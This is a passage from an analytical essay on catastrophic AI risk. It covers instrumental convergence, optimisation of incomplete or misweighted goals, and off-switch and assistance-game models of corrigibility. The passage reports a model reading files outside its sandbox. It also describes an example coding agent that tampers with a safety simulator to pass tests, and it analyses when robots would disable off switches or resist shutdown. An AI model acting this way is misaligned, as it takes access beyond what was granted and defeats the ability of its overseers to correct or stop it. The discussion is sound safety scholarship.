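To account for this, Gallow also looks at sequences of decisions. He finds that random desires produce a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, acts that leave less to chance, and acts that preserve one's present desires. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires preserving them. Random desires favour leaving less to chance because an act with many possible results has an expected score close to the average, whereas an act whose result is certain can score far above it. The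 best of several options is therefore more likely to be one with a fairly certain result.

These biases don't amount to a general bias towards power or resources. The bias towards more choices and the bias towards less chance can also conflict, because an act that opens up many later choices makes the final outcome harder to predict. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

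Gallow also questions whether an agent would seek power just because power is useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time if it stopped to gather resources.

The comparison with the billionaire may not fully extend to a superintelligence, because a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to fear failure. Gallow answers the suggestion that its costs would be low by noting that a cost is something an agent does not want, so we cannot know the machine's costs without knowing its desires. That is correct, and it helps people if the machine counts harm to them as a cost. An indifferent optimiser would count only the energy, materials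 and time it could have used elsewhere.

### A paperclip maker with its own control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for restraint. He models a "jungle" economy in which any agent can seize everything that weaker agents own. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining strength until it is the strongest agent and owns everything.

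Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker. It would use all the resources it could seize to gain still more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker would foresee this and never switch the specialist on, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on the paperclip maker. It would still use AIs that specialise in research, which Gans assumes cannot seize anything.

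Gans doubts that the paperclip maker could solve the problem by giving its specialist the right goal. A specialist that was never fully certain it had gathered enough power would have a reason to gather more and not to switch itself off. He is more worried about an AI that improves itself without creating a separate agent and stays committed to its original goal. In that case, the argument for restraint fails and the paperclip maker takes everything after all. He leaves open whether such a system is possible.

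The optimiser in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is this kind of agent, with a fixed goal and direct control of its actions. Gans's argument therefore protects people from an AI that needs more powerful successors and cannot control them, but not from one that is already stronger than everyone else. Even an AI that restrains itself could harm people in other ways. Gans infers that a powerless AI cannot leave humans worse off, because it has to get its resources through voluntary trade. But trade does not guarantee anyone a living, as the example of the horses shows, and a factory can overheat its neighbours' fields without owning them.

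### When power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a view between those of Bostrom and the critics. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Like Gallow, he assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, except that it maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes.

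If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power roughly fit the second case because they help with almost any goal, though he admits that this takes some idealisation.

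Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and in those cases the theory often makes no prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first of two positions, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

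The prediction becomes much stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer to be in any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent might still hold back if it could expect excellent results anyway or if the attempt would set back its goals too much. Tarsney expects the thesis to be of fairly little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous.

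The risk of failure, the resentment of others and the danger of losing control of a successor are good reasons for a weaker agent to limit what it takes, but they matter much less to a machine that nobody can stop. Other objections still apply to such a machine. It may value human lives, it may have a goal that it can achieve without using much, or it may not maximise anything. Omohundro expected advanced systems to come close to maximising in order to avoid needless losses, but Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind.

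Even absolute power need not come at someone else's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way to anyone who asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if people and a machine want to use the same land for different purposes, one side can be sure of getting its way only if the other cannot stop it. If the machine got near-absolute power, people would lose control of the land, and whether they would also starve would depend on what the machine wanted the land for.

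### Unauthorised access by current models

Developers can measure whether a model uses access that its task does not grant, such as someone else's login details, but no current test gives a model the chance to take over farmland. They usually run the access tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from the rest of a computer or network.

Developers also monitor their models in use. Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. The company found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running attempts to deceive people or evade oversight.

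During separate testing, however, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It shows, on a very small scale, that a trained model can take more access than people intended.

According to Anthropic, the unwanted actions it found through monitoring served the user's task, not an independent goal of the model's. This is reassuring about hidden plans, but it fits the instrumental convergence thesis well, because the machine in Minsky's example also had no hidden plan and took over the planet only to finish its task.

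An indifferent optimiser would overstep its task whenever doing so improved its score even slightly, so the low rate of overstepping fits less well with the idea that all capable systems behave like one. But the rate alone doesn't show how often the model could have gained by overstepping, and in most ordinary work it may have had nothing to gain.

It is harder still to say how a far more powerful system would behave. A model that people monitor and that could gain only a few files may have reason to hold back even if its only goal is to complete its task, but a machine that nobody could stop would not have that reason.

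## An optimiser given an incomplete or approximate version of human values

Given the objections to instrumental convergence, a machine nobody could stop might still spare people because it valued their lives. Developers would try to give it such values, and they would probably get much of them right. That may not be enough, because in the Bit Universe the agent destroyed the pattern people wanted even when it gave the human region some weight. So how much of what people care about does a goal have to include, and how accurately?

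In the Greek story, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and starves because his food does too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) treats the wish as an incomplete description of what Midas wanted, and uses a mathematical model to find out when optimising an incomplete goal leaves people worse off.

### Goals that leave something out

The model describes each state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, such as food, health or free time. People's utility U rises with each attribute. Each state has a cost that rises with each attribute, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

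Designers cannot list everything they care about, so the goal they give the machine depends on only J of the L attributes. The goal's value rises when any of those J attributes increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumption about the machine's methods is that it keeps changing the world until that value is as high as the budget allows.

According to their first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the goal does not mention food, but some food remains in that state. The machine could still raise its score by removing a little of the food and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the goal does mention, so the state would not be final.

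Benson-Tilsen and Soares reasoned in much the same way about an agent that is indifferent to a whole region. An optimiser with an incomplete version of human values can care about people in many ways and still take from them whatever its goal leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the goal. If every attribute has a floor of zero, a goal that gives equal weight to each attribute it includes leads to these results:

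| Attributes in the goal | Final state | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

With two attributes left out, people still get about 70% of the best possible total, but that total doesn't show whether they survive. People need a minimum of several different things to stay alive, whereas adding the attributes together implies that enough advertising revenue can make up for having nothing to eat. Pursuing a goal that covers almost everything in human life except air could kill everyone.

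The theorem assumes that removing an omitted attribute always frees resources and never interferes with the other attributes, which matters a great deal for survival. In the model, a machine told to maximise human happiness could therefore remove all the food and still have very happy people. In reality, people must be alive to be happy or to click on advertisements, so a goal that depends on living people gives the machine some reason to feed them. That protection lasts only while keeping people alive is the way to raise the score that takes the fewest resources. It doesn't cover anything people value that has no effect on the attributes in the goal.

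### How bad it can get

With a floor of zero, the total in the recommendation example never falls below 10. Other versions of the model have no such limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), where true utility is *x* + *y* and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the goal counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the machine cuts it to zero and raises happiness to 4.25, so the total is also 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the machine gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total drops to about −5.7. Lowering the floor further reduces the total further, but happiness never exceeds 4.33.

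Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general conditions for losses of this kind. Optimising an incomplete goal eventually takes people below any chosen level of utility, however low, if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal if and only if the model meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worse than the chosen level. It is plausible when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it requires.

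Neth thinks this condition does not capture what makes such optimisation harmful. It is too weak because it does not specify where the floors are. If people start with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, maximising happiness alone with a floor of zero raises their total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If nothing could be worse than human extinction, for example, the theorem would not apply, even though extinction would still be terrible.

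Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance". It holds if some attribute omitted from the goal is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The first theorem then implies that optimising the goal must end with people worse off than they are now. The condition is easy to meet for things that keep people alive. For example, there is breathable air today, and hardly anyone would prefer a world without it, whatever else that world contained.

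These results concern only where the process ends. Neth points out that they don't show how quickly the machine would get there, and that things may improve for a while before they get worse.

### Goodhart's law

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls while the machine's score keeps climbing. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, roughly that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. Research may improve at first, but eventually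 people publish many variations of the same paper.

The first theorem offers one explanation of why the measure stops working. The number of publications and the quality of research are correlated as long as nobody is trying very hard to publish more. Once someone is, any time spent checking results or developing original ideas could go into another paper instead.

However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that, when a proxy equals the true goal plus some error, the effect depends on how common extremely large errors are relative to extremely good options. Choosing the options with the highest proxy scores favours both good options and options with large errors. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors,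 searching harder continues to help. As large errors become relatively more common, more of the top scores come from errors. Searching harder then becomes useless, and in the worst cases it makes the expected result worse.

It is difficult to find out in advance how common the extreme errors are. A weak system rarely reaches the options where they occur, so its good record is poor evidence that a stronger system would avoid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. For a superintelligence, that would mean applying the pressure before anyone knew whether doing so was safe.

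### Keeping the rest fixed, or changing the goal in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to let the machine raise its score only in ways that leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the included attributes count towards the score as much as they matter to people, every increase in the score is then a real improvement. Suppose revenue and engagement in the recommendation example start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. If the machine has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise the other two to 3.74 each, bringing the total to 19.5. Without the restriction, the total would fall to 14.1.

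Holding the omitted attributes constant would also keep people fed, as long as they had enough to eat when the machine started. But the designers left these attributes out because they could not list or measure them, which makes it hard to have the machine hold them constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty, and say that trying to do it by restricting all changes to the world may not be robust.

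The other remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new goal or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the machine destroys a huge amount of something its goal omits in the first instant, for a tiny gain in something the goal includes. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately, which also gives up any benefit from it.

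Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise its score. People should then build the goal from the J attributes for which an extra unit currently adds the most utility relative to the resources it takes. In the recommendation example, these are the scarcest attributes. As long as the world stays close to its present state, any increase in the score makes people better off, and they can choose a new set of attributes before the world changes too much.

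In principle, this would protect the food supply as well. Food would become more valuable as it grew scarce, and people would add it to the goal before anyone starved. But the remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to notice the shortage and react, and keeps letting them change its goal. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to prevent changes to its goal, and a machine with a decisive strategic advantage could succeed in preventing them.

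Combining the two remedies gives an even better result in theory. At each step, the goal includes only the attributes that add the most and the least utility per extra unit of resources, and the machine holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world then approaches the best state people could have. Neth replies that people would need to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

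Neth suggests a less demanding policy of stopping the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse and then trying to build a better proxy. People would only need to know whether their lives were getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may take time to appear and other events may cause or hide it. For instance, a machine that wore out the soil could raise its score for years before the harvests failed.

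### A single misrated state

Suppose developers leave out none of our values. They train a system until its ratings of possible worlds agree with human ratings almost everywhere, and then let it optimise the world. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether that much agreement is good enough. The title refers to Yudkowsky's claim, in a 2009 essay, that human value is fragile, so optimising even a slightly altered version of it could produce a world worth nothing to us.

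Let *f*(*x*) be the value humans place on a state *x* of the world, *g*(*x*) the value the system places on it, and *k* the system's optimising power. When *k* is zero, the system leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. Increasing *k* raises the expected value of *g*, and as *k* grows without limit, practically all the probability moves to states where *g* is at or near its maximum. One such process multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(*k* × *g*(*x*)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

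Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic for *f* if increasing power always drives the expected human value towards the lowest value of any state. This must happen from every starting distribution that gives all states a nonzero probability, and for every process that fits the description above. The definition is demanding enough to exclude a *g* that gives its top rating to both a wonderful state and a terrible one, because some optimisers will choose the wonderful one. A milder version requires only that expected human value ends up no higher than some chosen level, η.

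Their first result concerns a world with a finite number of states, which both humans and the system rate from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Suppose humans rate some states higher than others but none as perfect. A single wrong rating can then lead the system to the state humans rate lowest. If the system gives that state a 1 and rates all the others correctly, a powerful optimiser will pursue it, because every other state has a lower rating.

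Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. If both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human rating | System's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If all four outcomes start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25%. Under the multiplying process it rises to 31% when *k* is 1, to 70% when *k* is 10 and to over 99% when *k* is 50. The ratings are equally accurate at every value of *k*, so the increase comes entirely from how hard the system pursues them.

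In this example the system is wrong about a quarter of all outcomes, which any sensible test would reveal. But every extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576, and a system that rates 99.9999% of them correctly can still get one wrong. A random check of 10,000 settings would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Railway engineers would check the crashes first, because they know what a crash looks like. Listing every way a superintelligence could make the Earth uninhabitable is much harder.

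The requirement becomes less strict if humans regard some states as perfect. When human ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic system has to misrate every perfect state and at least one other, because otherwise it might settle on a state that people think is perfect. People are therefore safer from this kind of failure when they consider more states perfect. If they considered a thousand of those million railway settings perfect, a catastrophic system would have to misrate at least 1,001 settings.

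Testing helps even less when the world varies continuously. Cross and colleagues represent each state by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. They require human and machine values to vary without sudden jumps. Developers choose a tolerance and a failure rate, and the training guarantees that the two values rarely differ by more than the tolerance. However strict this standard is, a catastrophic *g* can meet it by following *f* closely almost everywhere but having a narrow enough spike at the state that humans consider worst.

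If developers knew what the worst state was, and there was only one, they could concentrate their tests on it. This would rule out a spike at that exact state, but not at neighbouring states that are almost as bad.

### Everything counted, with the wrong weights

A spike at the worst possible state looks contrived. Developers seem more likely to include the right attributes but misjudge how much each one matters. Neth observes that leaving attributes out is only one way to simplify human values. Someone who doesn't know the right weights might just add all the attributes up, or might substitute a quantity that usually correlates with the one people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main results concern omitted attributes. Their first theorem also covers goals based on such a substitute, but not a goal that includes every attribute with the wrong weights.

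Cross and colleagues fill part of this gap. They consider goals that increase with every attribute humans care about, but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. Such a goal provides some protection, because the machine will always aim for a state in which no attribute could be higher without another being lower. But there are usually many such states, and people may hate some of them. If the attributes have upper and lower limits, some goal that counts every attribute will drive human value down to a given level η or below if and only if humans value at least one of these states at η or less.

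In their example, a restaurant trains an AI system to optimise for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients cost more, so the budget forces a compromise. If the restaurant serves as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction, neither attribute can improve without the other getting worse. Some goal that gives weight to both attributes will therefore lead the system to that outcome.

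The same thing can happen in the recommendation example. Suppose the goal includes all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. The machine then chooses about 10 units of revenue and 0.1 of each other attribute, for a total of 10.3. Diversity and well-being are still in the goal and get more than zero, but if one of them were food, people would be just as likely to starve as if the goal had left it out.

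Total catastrophe, where human value falls to its lowest possible level, is less likely for goals of this kind. Cross and colleagues show that it requires an unusual set of feasible states, in which at least one state cannot be improved without a sacrifice or worsened without a compensating gain. They regard this as possible but not very natural. The distinction matters less for human survival, because people can starve in a world that is far from the worst imaginable.

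These results show that some harmful goals meet the standard, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that under a strict standard the most natural goals would be well aligned with humans. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and an otherwise accurate set of values with one narrow spike is not simple. But Cross and colleagues cannot turn this into a probability without further assumptions about what counts as simple in training. Thorstad made a similar complaint about theorems that count rearrangements of an agent's values.

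The objection is strongest against the spike, which has to be in exactly the wrong place, whereas ordinary errors don't have to be so precise. If a system overrates a few strange states, strong optimisation will tend to find them, and people are then safe only if those states happen to contain what they need to live. The weights can also be wrong even if the function isn't strange, and developers have no obvious way to tell when the weights are right.

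### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a goal has to contain about human preferences to be safe. They study goals that judge only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A system that learns to copy human actions has a different kind of goal, since its score depends on what it does. Outcome-based goals are attractive because developers can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but that also makes them dangerous, because the machine can choose methods that nobody thought of.

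Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any expected result below a threshold that lies between two values. The higher one, the "contemporary value", is the best expected result from a system that knows nothing about either the world or human preferences. It is roughly how well off people are before they use any AI. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other, the "primordial value", is the best expected result from a superintelligent system that understands the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary goal. They take this value to be much lower, because such a system might rearrange everything in pursuit of states that mean nothing to people.

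In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a utility company uses a coding agent to run the software for an energy grid and rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The looser limits would fail the safety tests, so the agent changes the simulator. Its scores are excellent, but the grid is heading for a huge blackout. The company could change the goal to rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude them all beforehand.

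Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information that a safe goal must carry about what people really want:

I ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *I* is the amount of information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The safety threshold is *v*. The baseline *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might be, and *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome.

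Attainability matters because the outcome ranked highest under the machine's goal may be impossible, and the machine will then pursue the one ranked next highest. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the machine will have to go through about a million before it finds one it can bring about. The goal therefore has to rank enough outcomes correctly, not just one, to keep the machine from bringing about a bad one.

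Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the highest attainability is 10⁻⁶. The part in square brackets is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Dividing by 10⁻⁶ gives about 2.3 million bits. If the machine picked pairs of outcomes and people only said which they preferred, each answer would provide at most one bit, so people would have to answer at least 2.3 million questions.

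That many questions come to only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Developers already train language models on far more text, and much of it is about what people want. But the bound rises as attainability falls, and at 10⁻¹² it would be about 290 gigabytes of information about preferences alone. It also rises as the baseline gets closer to zero, because the part in square brackets grows. Marklund and colleagues expect the total to be prohibitive. An outcome in their model is a history of everything the agent will observe, so specifying just one might take terabytes. Any particular history is also very unlikely to be possible, so the goal might have to cover millions or billions of them.

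The theorem also assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under that assumption, knowing that people dislike one blackout would not help predict whether they dislike a blackout the next day. Real preferences are not independent in this way. People and machines can both generalise from a few examples, so a goal does not need to list every way people could starve.

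Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that *p* is now the highest attainability of any group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes might be either all possible or all impossible. In that case a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

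This is the weakest step in the argument. A group can be very broad, and an agent that cannot produce one particular history in which everyone has enough food may well be able to produce another. If the most attainable group had an attainability of 0.5, the threshold and baseline used above would give a minimum of less than 5 bits. A minimum that low would no longer give any reason to think that a safe goal was out of reach, though it would not prove that one was easy to write, since the theorem only rules out goals with too little information.

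The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is possible, which is doubtful too, because people mostly want the kinds of things their world can provide, such as food and company. The theorem applies only when developers fix the goal in advance and the machine pursues it as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the problem by updating the goal as the machine works or by limiting the machine's capabilities. They prove that limiting capabilities can make even a crude goal useful.

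Describing what people need to stay alive may take much less information than describing everything they value. Designers might specify adequate food, water, air and warmth for everyone, and make these conditions outweigh anything else in the goal. If the rest of the goal were an open-ended task, the machine would have reason to meet those conditions with as few resources as possible and use everything else for the task. People would then survive, but they would have only what the designers had specified.

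## An optimiser that learns what humans want as it acts

The designs in the previous section had goals fixed in advance, along with the mistakes in them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that the machine learn its goal as it acts. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* bases the proposal on three principles, restated in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

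### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world. At each step both receive the reward

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a fixed parameter that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Because the two share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody has written either aim into the game.

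An assistant's score is the human's own, unlike a paperclip maker's, which does not depend on farmland. If losing the farmland would be a disaster for people, it would lower the assistant's score just as severely. The Δ in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, which measures how much an agent could care about a region, is then as large for the human region as the stake people have in it. Even if the machine has no idea whether people prefer forests or car parks, a plan that starves them scores badly under every value of θ it considers plausible, provided they want to eat under all of those values. The designers still have to supply the possible values of θ and their starting probabilities, and most of the objections concern what happens if they get these wrong.

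### Waiting for an answer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

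Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, with equal chance, and the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself:

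| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication has any drawback, a robot that is certain what humans want never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Without that drawback, the robot would neither gain nor lose by deferring.

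Human mistakes also reduce the gain from waiting. If the robot's confidence is *p* and the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). A robot that leans towards acting will therefore wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is (*e* < 1 − *p*). At 90% confidence, it waits for someone who errs 5% of the time, since 8.5 is more than 8, but overrules someone who errs 20% of the time, since 7 is less than 8.

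Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might judge that every adult is as poorly placed to overrule it as the toddler is, and on most subjects it would be right.

The machine can also make the mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. With these numbers, a 2% chance of confusing "yes" with "no" would reduce the value of asking to about 39.7, and Rob would do better to book without asking.

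Designers could try to keep the robot deferential to humans by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### A machine that knows more than its user

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a robot has code that would delete files from a user's computer. The value of running the code depends on the operating system version, which only the user knows, and on the type of code, which only the robot knows.

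| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely. If the robot always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only on modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly rational user is better off on average when a robot that shares their interests sometimes acts without asking.

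Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligence would know almost everything the human knows on nearly every subject except what people want. There is no simple way to make it defer more, because telling the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. If the robot could pass on everything it had observed, the human could safely make every decision, but nobody could take in everything a superintelligence observes.

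In the file example, bypassing the user does no harm because the robot is right about the payoffs, but an off switch matters most when a robot is wrong about them.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky objects that a capable machine would do this, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

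*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that also prints an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates the objection with a robot that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch, which rules out blue. Suppose that filling the world with the right item is worth 100, that the wrong item is worth nothing, and that people left to themselves would achieve 60. If the robot had to guess between the other two theories, it could expect only 50, so it would let the programmer switch it off. But it could do better by refusing, studying people until it knows which item they want, and then filling the world with that item, for a value of nearly 100.

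If one of the three theories is true, people gain from the refusal as well. Yudkowsky worries that none of them is true. Evidence cannot lead the robot to a theory it has ruled out from the start, so it ends up confident in the red-paperclip theory. If it can foresee that it will finish learning and act on the result, it has reason to resist shutdown now.

Russell replies that the example works only because somebody gave the truth a probability of zero, which no designer should do. A machine with a broad range of theories about what humans want would act cautiously, ask permission and go on observing. It should ask permission even to keep observing unless doing so is certain to be harmless, which it may not be if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He adds that if the machine's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what the right goal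 would, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

In that last reply, closeness refers to results. The railway switches example showed that a system can agree with people about 99.9999% of possible states and still steer towards the worst one, so a machine whose *ratings* were 99.9% accurate would not necessarily give people 99.9% of what they want. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he doubts that anyone can yet state a rule that would end up close enough, and he thinks that even the right rule would produce a machine that serves people well but that they could not correct.

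*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) partly supports Russell. It argues that when someone asks a machine to shut down, the request is credible evidence of what that person wants, so an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and evading it. The argument does not cover an agent that is badly confused about human preferences, which is the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. He and Russell disagree about whether a machine could acquire a wrong model of people that no further evidence would correct.

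### A wrong model of people

This could happen in at least two ways, one of which is an ordinary programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can choose between a safe option worth 1 and a plan worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with the two values of θ equally likely. We can imagine the plan as a dam that is useful unless people downstream need the river. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot still values the plan at 2 if θ is 0 but values it at 54 if θ is 1.

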